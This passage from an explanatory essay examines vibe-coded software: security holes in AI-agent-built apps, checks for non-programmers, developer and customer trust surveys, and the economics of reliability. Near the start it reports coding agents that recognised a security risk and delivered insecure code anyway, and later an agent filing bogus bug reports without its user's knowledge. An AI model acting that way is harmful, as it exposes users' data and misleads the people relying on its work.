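| Request adds that the code should be "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

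Only two of the changes clearly improved on the baseline, and each cut the rate by more than half. The researchers think the detailed request did worst because the agent followed it literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. Neither asking the agent to review its own changes nor replacing Terra with the stronger model helped much.

No set-up removed every hole. If the production request cut holes by the same proportion in the average audited application, which had 5.9, about 2.5 would remain. Tasks that the agent had postponed and forgotten left holes in 28.6% of runs, with or without the extra security instructions. In 90 of the 434 runs where a hole came back, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. The experiment tested only for the original hole, so it doesn't show whether a set-up created others.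 Mehta's prompts did little to reduce wrong fixes, so the gain may be mostly in security.

### Limits of specification

Every check in the table compares the software with something that somebody specified or knew. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting program tested for one property, that its output is in order. A program that loses half the list and sorts the rest would pass, so the test also needs to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

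The clinic's double-booking test has the same weakness. It would pass an app that refused every booking, because no slot would have two patients. Another property, that a patient who asks for a free slot gets it when nobody else wants it, would catch this defect. But somebody has to think of each property, and people are least likely to think of conditions that nobody has encountered yet.

Checks can also flag correct behavior as a defect. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar.

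Some checks depend less on a detailed specification. An experienced reviewer may notice a problem that nobody mentioned, and a standard list of security rules can supply requirements that the user doesn't know about. That may explain why the security instructions and the request for production-ready code worked in the Deng experiment, where the request cut the rate for holes caused by unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%.

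### Checks for people who cannot read code

The clinic manager can use several of these checks, as long as she supplies the expected results herself:

- She can write scenarios in plain language, work out the answers by hand and try each one after every change.
- She can state rules such as "no slot ever has two patients" and ask the AI to write property-based tests for them that include simultaneous requests. A passing result is weaker evidence than her own scenarios, because she can't tell whether the tests check what she meant.
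- She can ask a different AI model to review the app, giving it her original request. An approval means little, but a specific complaint deserves attention.
- She can ask for code that is ready for production, and should avoid adding technical instructions that she doesn't understand. If the agent mentions a risk, she should ask it to remove the risk before continuing.

Her best check is probably to keep the paper diary for a month and compare it with the app's records, because the AI had no part in writing the diary. In 20 working days with 40 bookings each, she would find the wrong monthly total as soon as a patient cancelled. She would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing a double booking, and would find the late reminders only if the month included a clock change and she checked when the texts went out. The comparison would not show who else can read the bookings. Deng and colleagues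 advise treating such apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users, so before putting patients' details online she should pay a developer to review at least the code that controls access.

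## Do people distrust vibe-coded products, and do they have good reason?

Most developers trust AI-written code only under certain conditions, and many open-source maintainers are tired of receiving it. Both groups have good reason, because they regularly see its defects. Researchers know much less about how customers choosing a product react to AI-written software. A few surveys have asked people how they would feel about it, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which customers rate the same software with and without an AI label. Customer distrust of vibe-coded products is therefore asserted more often than it is measured. That distrust can still be reasonable, even in someone who has never seen such a product fail.

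### Developers who use AI tools

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers in its 2025 annual survey how far they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. Waters reports in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. The most common frustration, which 66% chose, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29% for trust and appears to swap the two frustration figures, with 45% for the almost-right answers and 66% for the time spent fixing them.

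A year later trust seemed to have soared. In October 2026, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) put the share with some trust in AI output at more than 87%, up from 31%. The survey had 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered this question. But Stack Overflow had changed the answers on offer:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
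| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the top answer in 2026 without changing her mind, because choosing it only means she trusts what she has checked. The share is 23% if trust means relying on AI for many tasks, and 7% if that includes important decisions.

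Developers' general attitude to AI tools is a better guide to the trend. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 72% were favourable and 6% unfavourable in 2024, and 60% and 20% in 2025. The 2026 figures are 62% and 22%. Opinion worsened in 2025 and has hardly changed since, so most of the apparent jump in trust probably comes from the new wording.

Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample of developers either, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask a chatbot all their questions may visit less, so the survey may overstate distrust.

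Nearly half of them chose being able to verify the output easily, a condition that suits obvious defects but not silent ones. Developers seem to assign work to AI accordingly. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In 2025, 72% of the developers surveyed said vibe coding was not part of their professional work. The surveys therefore mostly measure trust among people who can check the code.

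### Maintainers and "vibe slop"

Maintainers have a different problem, because they must judge code that somebody else prompted. For the May Wall Street Journal column *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, Mims (2026) interviewed Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, who built Pi, the software at the core of the popular AI agent OpenClaw. They use "vibe slop" for software that people make by prompting an AI instead of designing and testing it. Zechner said software is now "very, very buggy compared to before" and expects many startups that depend on vibe coding to fold.

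Neither man opposes AI, and both use it for drudge work, which makes their warning more credible. But the warning rests on their experience, not a count of defects. Zechner's main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose flickering screen and high memory use he blamed on its developers' use of AI. Catherine Wu, who leads the product at Anthropic, attributed the flicker to a team that was moving fast and prioritizing new features, and said it was largely fixed. Both explanations could be true, since AI lets a team move that fast. Flicker is an obvious defect, so it is poor evidence about subtle ones.

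The maintainers' case is stronger on the burden of review. Shortly before the interview, Zechner had banned a programmer whose AI agent was filing bogus error reports without the programmer's knowledge. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ronacher describes reports that start from a real problem but bury it under an AI's confident and usually inaccurate guesses about the cause. He distrusts these additions, so he now wants reporters to state only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

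GitHub had begun to respond before the column appeared. In February, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* described how contributions had become easier to create but no easier to review. The curl project, for example, had stopped paying rewards for bug reports after receiving many AI-generated security reports, each of which took hours to check. GitHub let maintainers restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. On 17 June, GitHub (2026) added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once.

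The limit is a response to volume, since it applies to everyone without write access, whether or not they use AI, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. Those totals include human work, and a maintainer of the package manager Homebrew says enthusiastic users were already sending too many near-identical changes before AI made the problem worse. Maintainers' resentment is partly about fairness. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* quotes a maintainer who asks how much time to spend on something its author "didn't spend any time on".

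In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them.

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They would block approval while still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
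| Working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Unclear ownership would make them pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. That is sensible, because tests written by the same AI can repeat the mistakes in its code. These are self-reports, though, and reviewers may act differently when they have a queue of changes waiting.

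### Does the label change how reviewers judge code?

Researchers test whether reviewers distrust the code or just the words "used AI" by showing them identical code and varying the label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four snippets. The page for each snippet said, at random, that its author had or had not used AI and was either at the most junior level or a principal engineer. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.06, so it may have had no effect. The junior title lowered them by 0.18.

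Earlier experiments had found a penalty for using AI. In one that Butler and colleagues describe, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The whole difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, which may explain why there was no penalty there.

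Some of the engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message above the code, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they had seen it. The label also presented AI as a tool that a human author had used, which fits AI-assisted programming better than vibe coding. In an older experiment with 37 students, changes labelled as written by a machine did slightly worse. Rahman and colleagues describe a newer experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

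A label can also change what reviewers look for without changing their verdict. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of the 32 participants applied different criteria to code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors but more untidiness, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. AI-written programs often run normally but give wrong results, so the less trusting participants had the more useful focus.

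These results are compatible with Rahman's survey. The experiments hold the code constant, while real AI-written pull requests can differ from human ones in size, quality and whether anybody can explain them. Reviewers may be reacting mostly to those differences.

### What customers say and do

*1 in 4 Americans Would Abandon Their Favorite Apps* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 US consumers commissioned by the security company Legit Security. A quarter would lose trust in their favourite app if they learned that it used AI-written code, and 26% would try to avoid all such apps if AI-written code had caused a vulnerability. Crowdfund Insider's *Consumers Unaware of AI’s Prevalance in App Design* (2025), apparently describing the same survey, adds that 34% of Gen Z respondents would trust an app more if it used AI-written code.

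Legit Security sells products for securing AI-written code, so it benefits when people worry about that code. The questions were also hypothetical, and people often say they will give up a product and then keep it. If the answers are accurate, about three-quarters of respondents would not lose trust in their favourite app. The survey asked about AI-written code in general, and people might have responded more harshly to the term "vibe-coded".

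Video games are the closest thing to a test of how real customers react. Since January 2024 the online shop Steam has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of games with this notice than in negative reviews of games without it. Part of the difference arises because players are more likely to complain about AI when the shop page mentions it. The notice also doesn't cover vibe coding. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), Steam's current rule applies to AI-made content that ships with the game, such as art or voices, but not to AI tools used in development.

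Steam games that disclose AI use have lower review scores, by 11.9 points in one comparison, but *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) warns against attributing the gap to the disclosure or the games' quality, because the comparison group included only well-liked games, with scores above 80%. Players also keep buying games that disclose AI use, which have earned an estimated $660 million in total. About a fifth of the games released on Steam in 2025 disclosed it.

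The penalty for an AI label is clearer outside software. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people saw identical work with different labels. In one, 565 participants rated paintings labelled AI-generated as less beautiful and less meaningful. Readers also preferred news articles they believed a person had written. These effects may not carry over to a booking app, because people value a painting partly for who made it, while patients mostly want the booking to be right.

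### Why a good demonstration proves little

Suppose a customer has seen an app work and has never seen it fail. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that the app is sound. Say that a sound app gets through a demonstration 99.9% of the time, failing only when something like the internet connection lets it down, and that an app with a subtle defect gets through 98% of the time. If the customer starts with even odds, then after one successful demonstration

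P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.999) / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 50.5%

The demonstration has raised her confidence by half a percentage point, because a flawed app would almost certainly have passed too. Twenty independent successes would raise it to 59%, and reaching 95% would take 154. One failure has a far larger effect:

P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 4.8%

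She would then need about 156 clean demonstrations to return to even odds. So someone who stops trusting an app after one unexplained error may be reasoning well.

Real demonstrations are usually weaker evidence than this, because a seller can show only the cases that work and viewers can mistake a silent failure for a success.

When the demonstration proves so little, the customer's opinion depends almost entirely on what she believed beforehand, which she can base on how such apps usually turn out. Deng and colleagues found exploitable security holes in 91% of the live vibe-coded applications they audited. If she takes the clinic's app to be typical of those, she should put the chance that it has no such hole at about 9%. A smooth demonstration shouldn't change that estimate, because these holes don't show in ordinary use, so she can reasonably distrust the app without having seen a bug.

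This argument also applies to human-written software, since many small applications by human programmers probably have holes. Distrusting vibe-coded software *more* is justified only with evidence that it is worse on average, such as the higher rate of issues that CodeRabbit found in AI-written changes in 2025.

### Polish and the market for lemons

A professional look used to give customers another clue that an app was carefully built, because it took work to achieve. As an invented example, suppose half of all apps are carefully built, and 80% of those look professional, compared with 20% of the careless ones. An app that looks professional then has an 80% chance of being carefully built. If AI now gives 95% of careful apps and 90% of careless ones the same look, that chance falls to 51%. GitHub describes the same change in code, where "a polished change and a rough draft look the same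 in the queue". It says effort never guaranteed quality but did filter for people who had engaged with a project.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. A lemon, in American slang, is a bad used car. A simple version of his argument runs as follows:

1. Owners know what their cars are worth, from nothing up to some maximum, with every value equally common. Each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner.
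2. At any price *p* up to that maximum, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner.
3. That car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price.

Nobody buys at any price, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Good cars stay off the market because their owners can't get a fair price when bad cars are also for sale.

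The same could happen to booking apps. Suppose a sound app is worth €1,000 a year to a clinic, a flawed one is worth €200, and half the apps on sale are flawed. A clinic that can't tell them apart should pay at most €600. If careful review and testing bring a builder's costs to €700, careful builders will leave the market, and clinics that realize this will pay only €200 for the remaining apps. This is more likely now that polish is cheap, because careless builders used to have to spend money on it and buyers could treat it as a sign of quality.

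The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know which cars are lemons, while vibe coders often don't know what is wrong with their own apps. The clinic manager would sincerely tell another clinic that her monthly totals are right. Buyers face the same uncertainty either way, but a promise made in good faith is less reliable when the seller can't check it. People also keep using more AI-written software despite their doubts, so there is no sign yet that the market is collapsing.

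Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep such markets working, because buyers can use them to judge quality without inspecting the product. Similar arrangements are appearing for software. GitHub's limits include a list of trusted contributors, and the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto has built a system called Vouch, in which trusted maintainers must vouch for newcomers before they can take part. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?* (2026), published by the security software company ESET, notes that a vibe-coded app is not necessarily dangerous, but advises customers to check who the developer is, how long they have been around and what negative reviews mention about security and privacy. Relying on reputation puts careful newcomers at a disadvantage, because they haven't built one yet.

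### When distrust goes too far

People may also judge machines more harshly than the evidence warrants. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants base their pay on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, errors included, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

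Some extra caution about AI's mistakes is justified. A person's mistake may be a one-off, whereas Mehta's coding agents often submitted much the same wrong patch on every attempt. That doesn't justify the choices of participants in the forecasting experiments, who gave up money by backing the worse forecaster. The effect isn't universal either. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. None of these experiments on trust involved AI-written software.

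If algorithm aversion extends to vibe-coded products, people probably lose trust over the wrong defects. They react to errors they see, so an app with a misaligned calendar would lose more trust than one that overpays a doctor for two years without anyone noticing.

Reasonable caution about AI is sometimes hard to tell apart from aversion. A poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI were proven more accurate than a human. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone and 81% on both. Wanting both is reasonable, since a second reader may catch what the AI misses. The 14% are the clearer case of aversion, because they would turn down the more accurate reader.

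An AI label also doesn't distinguish careful builders from careless ones. A developer who reviewed every line and a manager who reviewed none could both truthfully write "made with AI". Game developers complain that Steam's notice alone attracts bad reviews, however little AI they used. Tim Sweeney, the CEO of Epic Games, thinks such notices make no sense because AI will soon be involved in nearly all production. His argument is stronger for code than for art. In a separate Legit Security survey of 400 security professionals and developers, 96% said their companies used generative AI to build or deliver applications. A label that nearly every product should carry can't help customers choose between them, and builders who disclose honestly lose sales to those who don't disclose. Customers would learn more from knowing whether a competent person had reviewed the code and would take responsibility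 for it.

Most customers have no such information. In the consumer survey that Crowdfund Insider describes, 29% said they didn't know how apps are built, and 78% believed that developers write at least half of an average mobile app's code. People who distrust vibe-coded software on principle can't avoid it if they don't know which software is vibe-coded. The clinic's patients see an ordinary booking page, with no notice that an AI wrote the code and that nobody has read it.

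## How reliable must software be before people will use it?

How reliable software must be depends on how much harm a failure does. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses is good enough for a sports club's rota but not for a payroll. People can therefore use more and more vibe-coded software while doubting its quality, as long as they mostly use it where failures do little harm. Figures on use partly fit this explanation, but many builders hope to sell what they make, and some failures would then affect their customers.

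### Benefit and the cost of failure

Let *b* be the benefit of using a program once instead of the next best alternative, *p* the share of uses that fail, and *c* the cost of a failure. Using the program without checking its results is worthwhile if

*b* > *p* × *c*

Suppose that two equally good programs each bring a benefit of €1 per use and fail once in 1,000 uses. If a failure in the club's rota costs €20, because somebody has to find a volunteer at short notice, failures cost 2 cents per use on average and the rota is well worth using. If a failure in the payroll costs €5,000, failures cost €5 per use, and the company loses an average of €4 each time it uses the program.

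The highest failure rate worth accepting is *b*/*c*, which is one in 20 for the rota and one in 5,000 for the payroll. Nobody knows a program's failure rate *p* in advance. By the rule of three, showing that *p* is no higher than *b*/*c* takes about 3*c*/*b* uses without a failure, or 60 for the rota and 15,000 for the payroll. If each use is one monthly payslip, a company with 50 employees would need 25 years to reach 15,000.

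The rule compares averages, so a small firm that could not survive a single €5,000 mistake should demand higher reliability. It also depends on people's estimates of *p* and *c*, which are probably too low for silent defects because users rarely notice them.

### When checking decides the matter

Suppose that the user can check each result for a cost *k*, and that the check catches a share *d* of the failures before they do any harm. The value of each use is then

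*b* − *k* − (1 − *d*) × *p* × *c*

With a check that catches nine failures in ten, the two programs compare as follows:

| | Club rota | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Value per use without checking | €0.98 | −€4.00 |
| Value per use with a 30-cent check | €0.70 | €0.20 |
| Value per use with a 60-cent check | €0.40 | −€0.10 |

Checking the rota saves only 1.8 cents per use, so a check that costs more than that is not worthwhile. For the payroll, the program is worth using only if the check costs less than 50 cents. A clerk who can compare each payslip with last month's in a few seconds will benefit from the program, but one who has to recalculate every payslip by hand will not. This may be why developers' trust in AI output depends so much on how easily they can verify it.

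A code review costs money only once, so its value depends on how much people use the program. Suppose a developer charges €2,000 and cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. The payroll program would then be worth 50 cents per use and would recover the fee after 4,000 payslips. The rota program would need about 111,000 uses to do the same, which no club will reach, so the club is right to skip the review.

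### Reliability in nines

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. For somebody who performs thirty actions a day with a program, the difference looks like this:

| Success rate per action | Average time between failures | Chance of a failure in a 30-day month | Clean uses needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 days | Almost certain | 300 |
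| 99.9% | 33 days | 59% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 11 months | 9% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 9 years | 1% | 300,000 |

Each step in the first column cuts the number of failures to a tenth, even though the percentages look almost the same. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures from about two a week to about one a month, which a user is likely to notice. The difference also grows for tasks with many actions. If a task takes 20 actions and any failure spoils it, it succeeds 82% of the time at 99% reliability and 98% of the time at 99.9%.

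A program's owner sees more failures than any one user does. If 1,000 customers a day each perform 30 actions, and each action succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 30 actions fail every day, although about 97% of the customers have no trouble. The owner may get complaints every day, even though someone who uses the app daily would see a failure only about once a month.

If nine failures in ten are silent, a program with two nines feels as if it had three.

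### Why each further nine tends to be harder

Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much evidence to demonstrate. The clinic needs 15 weeks of error-free bookings to show that its app is 99.9% reliable. It would need about three years to show 99.99% and 29 years to show 99.999%, and the app would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Further testing also tends to help less and less, as it did with the military-style control system. An exception is when a single defect causes most of a program's failures, since fixing it can add two nines of reliability at once. Such defects tend to be obvious, so a vibe coder will usually have fixed them early on.

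Outside services also limit an app's reliability. If each booking depends on five of them, such as hosting, a database and a text-message provider, and each works 99.9% of the time, all five will be working at once only about 99.5% of the time. Even with perfect code, the builder could reach 99.9% only by adding backup services or designing the app to keep working when one service fails.

Nobody seems to have measured how the reliability of vibe-coded apps changes as their makers keep working on them. The closest evidence is developers' experience. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, a team building a code-analysis tool did "weeks of work in minutes" at first, and each part worked well by itself, but problems appeared when the parts had to work together. In another project, the AI rewrote how one service checked that users had signed in, and the services that depended on it began refusing requests.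 Such small inconsistencies took many hours to resolve. This fits the idea that the last stretch of development is the slowest, but the team did not measure reliability, and its graph of early speed and later trouble is not based on data.

### How much people use it

Use of vibe-coding tools is growing fast. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that people created more than 60 million projects between the tool's launch in November 2024 and August 2026, and that the apps received over 900 million visits a month. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna (2026), who runs growth at the company, gives November figures of 1.2 million new projects a week and more than a billion monthly visits. That is about 170,000 projects a day, up from the 100,000 the company reported early in the year. No one outside the company has published a check of these numbers.

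The August figures work out to about 15 visits per project per month. The typical project probably gets far fewer, since popular apps get a large share of the visits. Even at 15 visits a month, a defect that one visit in 1,000 triggers would take more than five years to appear.

Lovable also reports that employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have used it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Now you can have an agent navigate it* that employees often found the tool themselves. The figure therefore doesn't show that these companies approved Lovable or depend on anything built with it.

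In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), independent researchers Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined 12,794 GitHub projects started after late August 2025. They looked for traces of coding agents, such as an agent's settings files or its name credited on a change. Between 72% and 76% of the projects used agents, compared with 26% to 33% of 127,670 older ones. The lower figure in each range counts visible traces, and the higher one adds an estimate for projects that hide them. An earlier round of the research, *Agentic Much?* (2026), put the share among older projects at 22% to 29%.

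Many developers review what their agents write, so using an agent is not the same as vibe coding. The sample also leaves out small projects, and many of its new projects are tools for AI agents, made by people who are unusually keen on AI. But the new projects that used agents also used them more heavily than the older ones did. Agents helped with more than a fifth of the saved changes in 41% of these new projects, compared with 21% of the older ones.

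### More apps than users want

The number of new phone apps has grown much faster than app downloads. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). That was twice as many as in the first half of 2025, but according to Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, downloads rose by only 2%. The download figure includes older apps, so it doesn't show how the new ones did, but most of the extra apps probably have few users.

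Apple now has far more software to review. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, cites a figure of more than 1,000 submissions an hour from the company's June developer conference. At that rate, Apple would receive over four million submissions in six months, about eight times the number of new apps, so the figure probably includes updates and repeated attempts.

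Apple has responded partly by removing low-value apps, according to Hardy's *Apple clears the clutter out of the App Store* (2026). Apple's app reviews have also slowed down for some developers. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) quotes anonymous small and mid-sized game studios, who say that approvals used to take one or two days and now take several weeks in some cases. The site blames a flood of AI-made apps and games. But the studios saw no similar slowdown at Google's store, so Apple's way of handling the flood may matter as much as its size.

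Neither response does much about subtle defects. Usefulness and popularity don't show whether an app is free of errors such as wrong totals. A reviewer who tries an app briefly will find mostly obvious defects, as its maker did. Slow reviews could also keep a defective version in use for longer if repairs have to wait in the same queue as new apps.

Reliability is only one of the things users care about. *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the small app developer Obelisk Club, covers 178,637 apps that had appeared in the store's top charts. In one-star and two-star reviews, 12.7% of complaints were about price or subscriptions, 10.9% about bugs and 10% about logging in. Some login problems are also bugs, so complaints about faults may well outnumber those about price. About a fifth of the apps had not been updated for a year or more, so people evidently keep using software that nobody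 is actively maintaining. The data cover all charting apps, whether or not they were AI-generated.

### Internal tools and customers

Practitioners broadly agree about where vibe coding is appropriate. *Vibe Coding in Practice* recommends it for internal tools, early ideas, user interface mock-ups and experimental features, and warns of the risks in production and safety-sensitive systems. Security flaws are one reason for caution. An automatic scan of seven early vibe-coded prototypes, none longer than about 6,000 lines, reported 970 security issues and rated 801 of them highly severe. Some are probably false alarms, since the count comes from a single scanner.

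This advice does not treat all customer-facing use as unsafe by default. The harsher statements come largely from Appian, which sells software for automating business processes. Its chief executive, Matt Calkins, considers vibe coding fit only for applications that need little reliability, according to theCUBE's summary of its interview with him. He contrasts it with development from a written specification, which his company offers. Appian also quotes a warning from the research firm Gartner about "throwaway, not-for-production software". Calkins's distinction is reasonable, but Appian gains if companies accept it.

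Lovable's published customer stories show a similar split, although the company chose them to advertise its product. Zendesk describes internal training tools and a product-planning app, and Handshake describes a campaign planner. The customer-facing examples come mostly from founders with less to lose, and include a fashion app with hundreds of thousands of customers and a travel app used in more than 100 countries. One exception is the staffing company Nursa, where an executive built a product for nursing schools in a weekend.

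Failures in internal software can still be serious, because the people who depend on its results are not always the people who use it. Only the clinic's staff see the monthly total, but the doctor's pay depends on it. At Checkr, which runs background checks for employers, the operations team used Lovable to fix a problem in its quality-checking process and now handles ten times as many reports. If such a tool let a wrong report through, the person harmed would be a job applicant who never saw the tool.

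### A survey of IT leaders

Appian has also tried to measure what happens when companies put such software to work. Appian's *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) introduces a name for applications that people build in isolation and that others then struggle to understand, connect or maintain. According to Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026), the research company Censuswide questioned 200 senior IT leaders and AI decision-makers at large UK businesses between 21 and 30 October 2026. The main results were:

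| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted applications are faster to build but take longer to bring into production | 71% |
| At least a tenth of the innovation budget goes on isolated applications | 79% |
| These applications will increase technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts in the code | 96% |

Shepherd (2026) adds in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* that more than half expected to spend at least 20% of their innovation budgets on deploying, supporting and maintaining AI-built applications within two years.

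The first result is the most relevant because it fits the idea that a working demonstration is the easy part, but it doesn't show why production takes longer. The cause could be defects, security approvals, or the work of connecting an app to older systems. The spending behind the 79% includes developing the applications as well as repairing them, and a company might be happy to spend a tenth of its innovation budget that way, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The answers are also estimates, not audited accounts. Business Quarter warns readers to consider Appian's commercial interest, since the company sells integrated development as the remedy.

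### Why use can grow while trust falls

Developers' opinion of AI tools worsened in 2025 and has not recovered, yet use keeps rising. The two are compatible because AI has made software much cheaper to build. If building a program costs *F* and people use it *N* times, it is worth building when

*N* × (*b* − *p* × *c*) > *F*

Suppose a programmer would charge the club €10,000 to write its rota program. If the program failed once in 1,000 uses, the club would need about 10,200 uses to recover the money, which would take 28 years at one use a day. If the club vibe-coded the program for €20 and it failed ten times as often, the club would need 25 uses. The club has good reason to trust the vibe-coded program less than the programmer's, but also good reason to use it, because without AI it would have had no rota program.

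Many people also build software for themselves or their own team. They know what the result should look like, so they notice more failures. They can work around a fault, and they have no customers to compensate. These advantages weaken when the builder leaves because, as Business Quarter points out, an application may depend on knowledge that only its builder has.

Small audiences seem to be common for vibe-coded software. The 335 projects that Hora and colleagues studied had a median of nine GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and only 21 had more than 100. Lovable's 15 visits per project and the App Store's flat downloads suggest the same.

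But low stakes cannot explain all the growth. In Lovable's user survey, nearly eight in ten were building a business or side project that they hoped would make money, and more than a third of those already had revenue. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable* that 80% of the tool's builders are non-technical. If both figures describe the same group, more than half of it is non-technical and hopes to make money from what it builds.

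People who sell software, or use it to store other people's data, don't bear the full cost of its failures. Suppose the clinic's app saves the manager €1 per booking, but one booking in 1,000 leads to a failure that costs her €100 and a patient €5,000. Following the rule, she compares the €1 with her own expected cost of 10 cents per booking and keeps the app, even though the expected cost to her and her patients together is €5.10. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that the software is reliable enough.

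### Getting into higher-stakes use

Audits, warranties, liability, support contracts and a track record could all make people more willing to use vibe-coded software where failures are expensive. There is much more evidence that buyers want such assurances than that the assurances work.

An audit replaces some of the user's own checking with an expert's. SiliconANGLE's *Code is cheap. Mistakes are expensive* (2026) reports that business buyers want systems that can pass audits, though the outlet was a paid media partner of the Appian event it was covering. Lovable has added automatic security scans, controls on who may publish an app, and security pages that customers can attach to their apps. It is also certified under AIUC-1, which it describes as the first security standard for AI agents. The certificate presumably covers how Lovable runs its agent, not each of the 60 million projects,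 and none of these measures shows that the clinic's monthly total is right.

A warranty moves the cost of failure to the seller. If the seller of the payroll program pays €4,900 of the €5,000 loss from each failure, the buyer's expected loss falls from €5 to 10 cents per use, and the program becomes worth using. The seller then expects to pay €4.90 per use, far more than the 90 cents of value the buyer gets. A seller whose program fails once in 100,000 uses would expect to pay only about 5 cents. Reliable sellers can therefore afford warranties that unreliable ones can't, so offering one is a sign of quality.

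Warranties work less well for vibe-coded software. A seller who hasn't read the code can't estimate the failure rate well enough to set a price. One defect may also affect every customer in the same month, and a seller working alone could not pay all the claims. Buyers claim only for failures they notice, so a seller can cheaply offer a generous warranty on a program whose failures mostly go unnoticed.

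Nobody seems to have published figures on how often vibe-coded products come with warranties or support contracts, or on whether these influence buyers' choices. If courts and buyers accept Lovable's position that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data, whoever builds an app with it carries the risk. A support contract would have given the basketball club somebody to call before its game, but the supplier would first have to understand the code, which takes the kind of review that vibe coding skips.

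People can judge a track record without an expert, but software with few users builds one slowly. A supplier with 1,000 clinics on one booking program would handle 40,000 bookings a day, enough to show 99.99% reliability within the first day if nothing failed. The manager's own app would take about three years to show the same. The supplier's record would cover silent defects only if some of those clinics checked the program's results against their own records.
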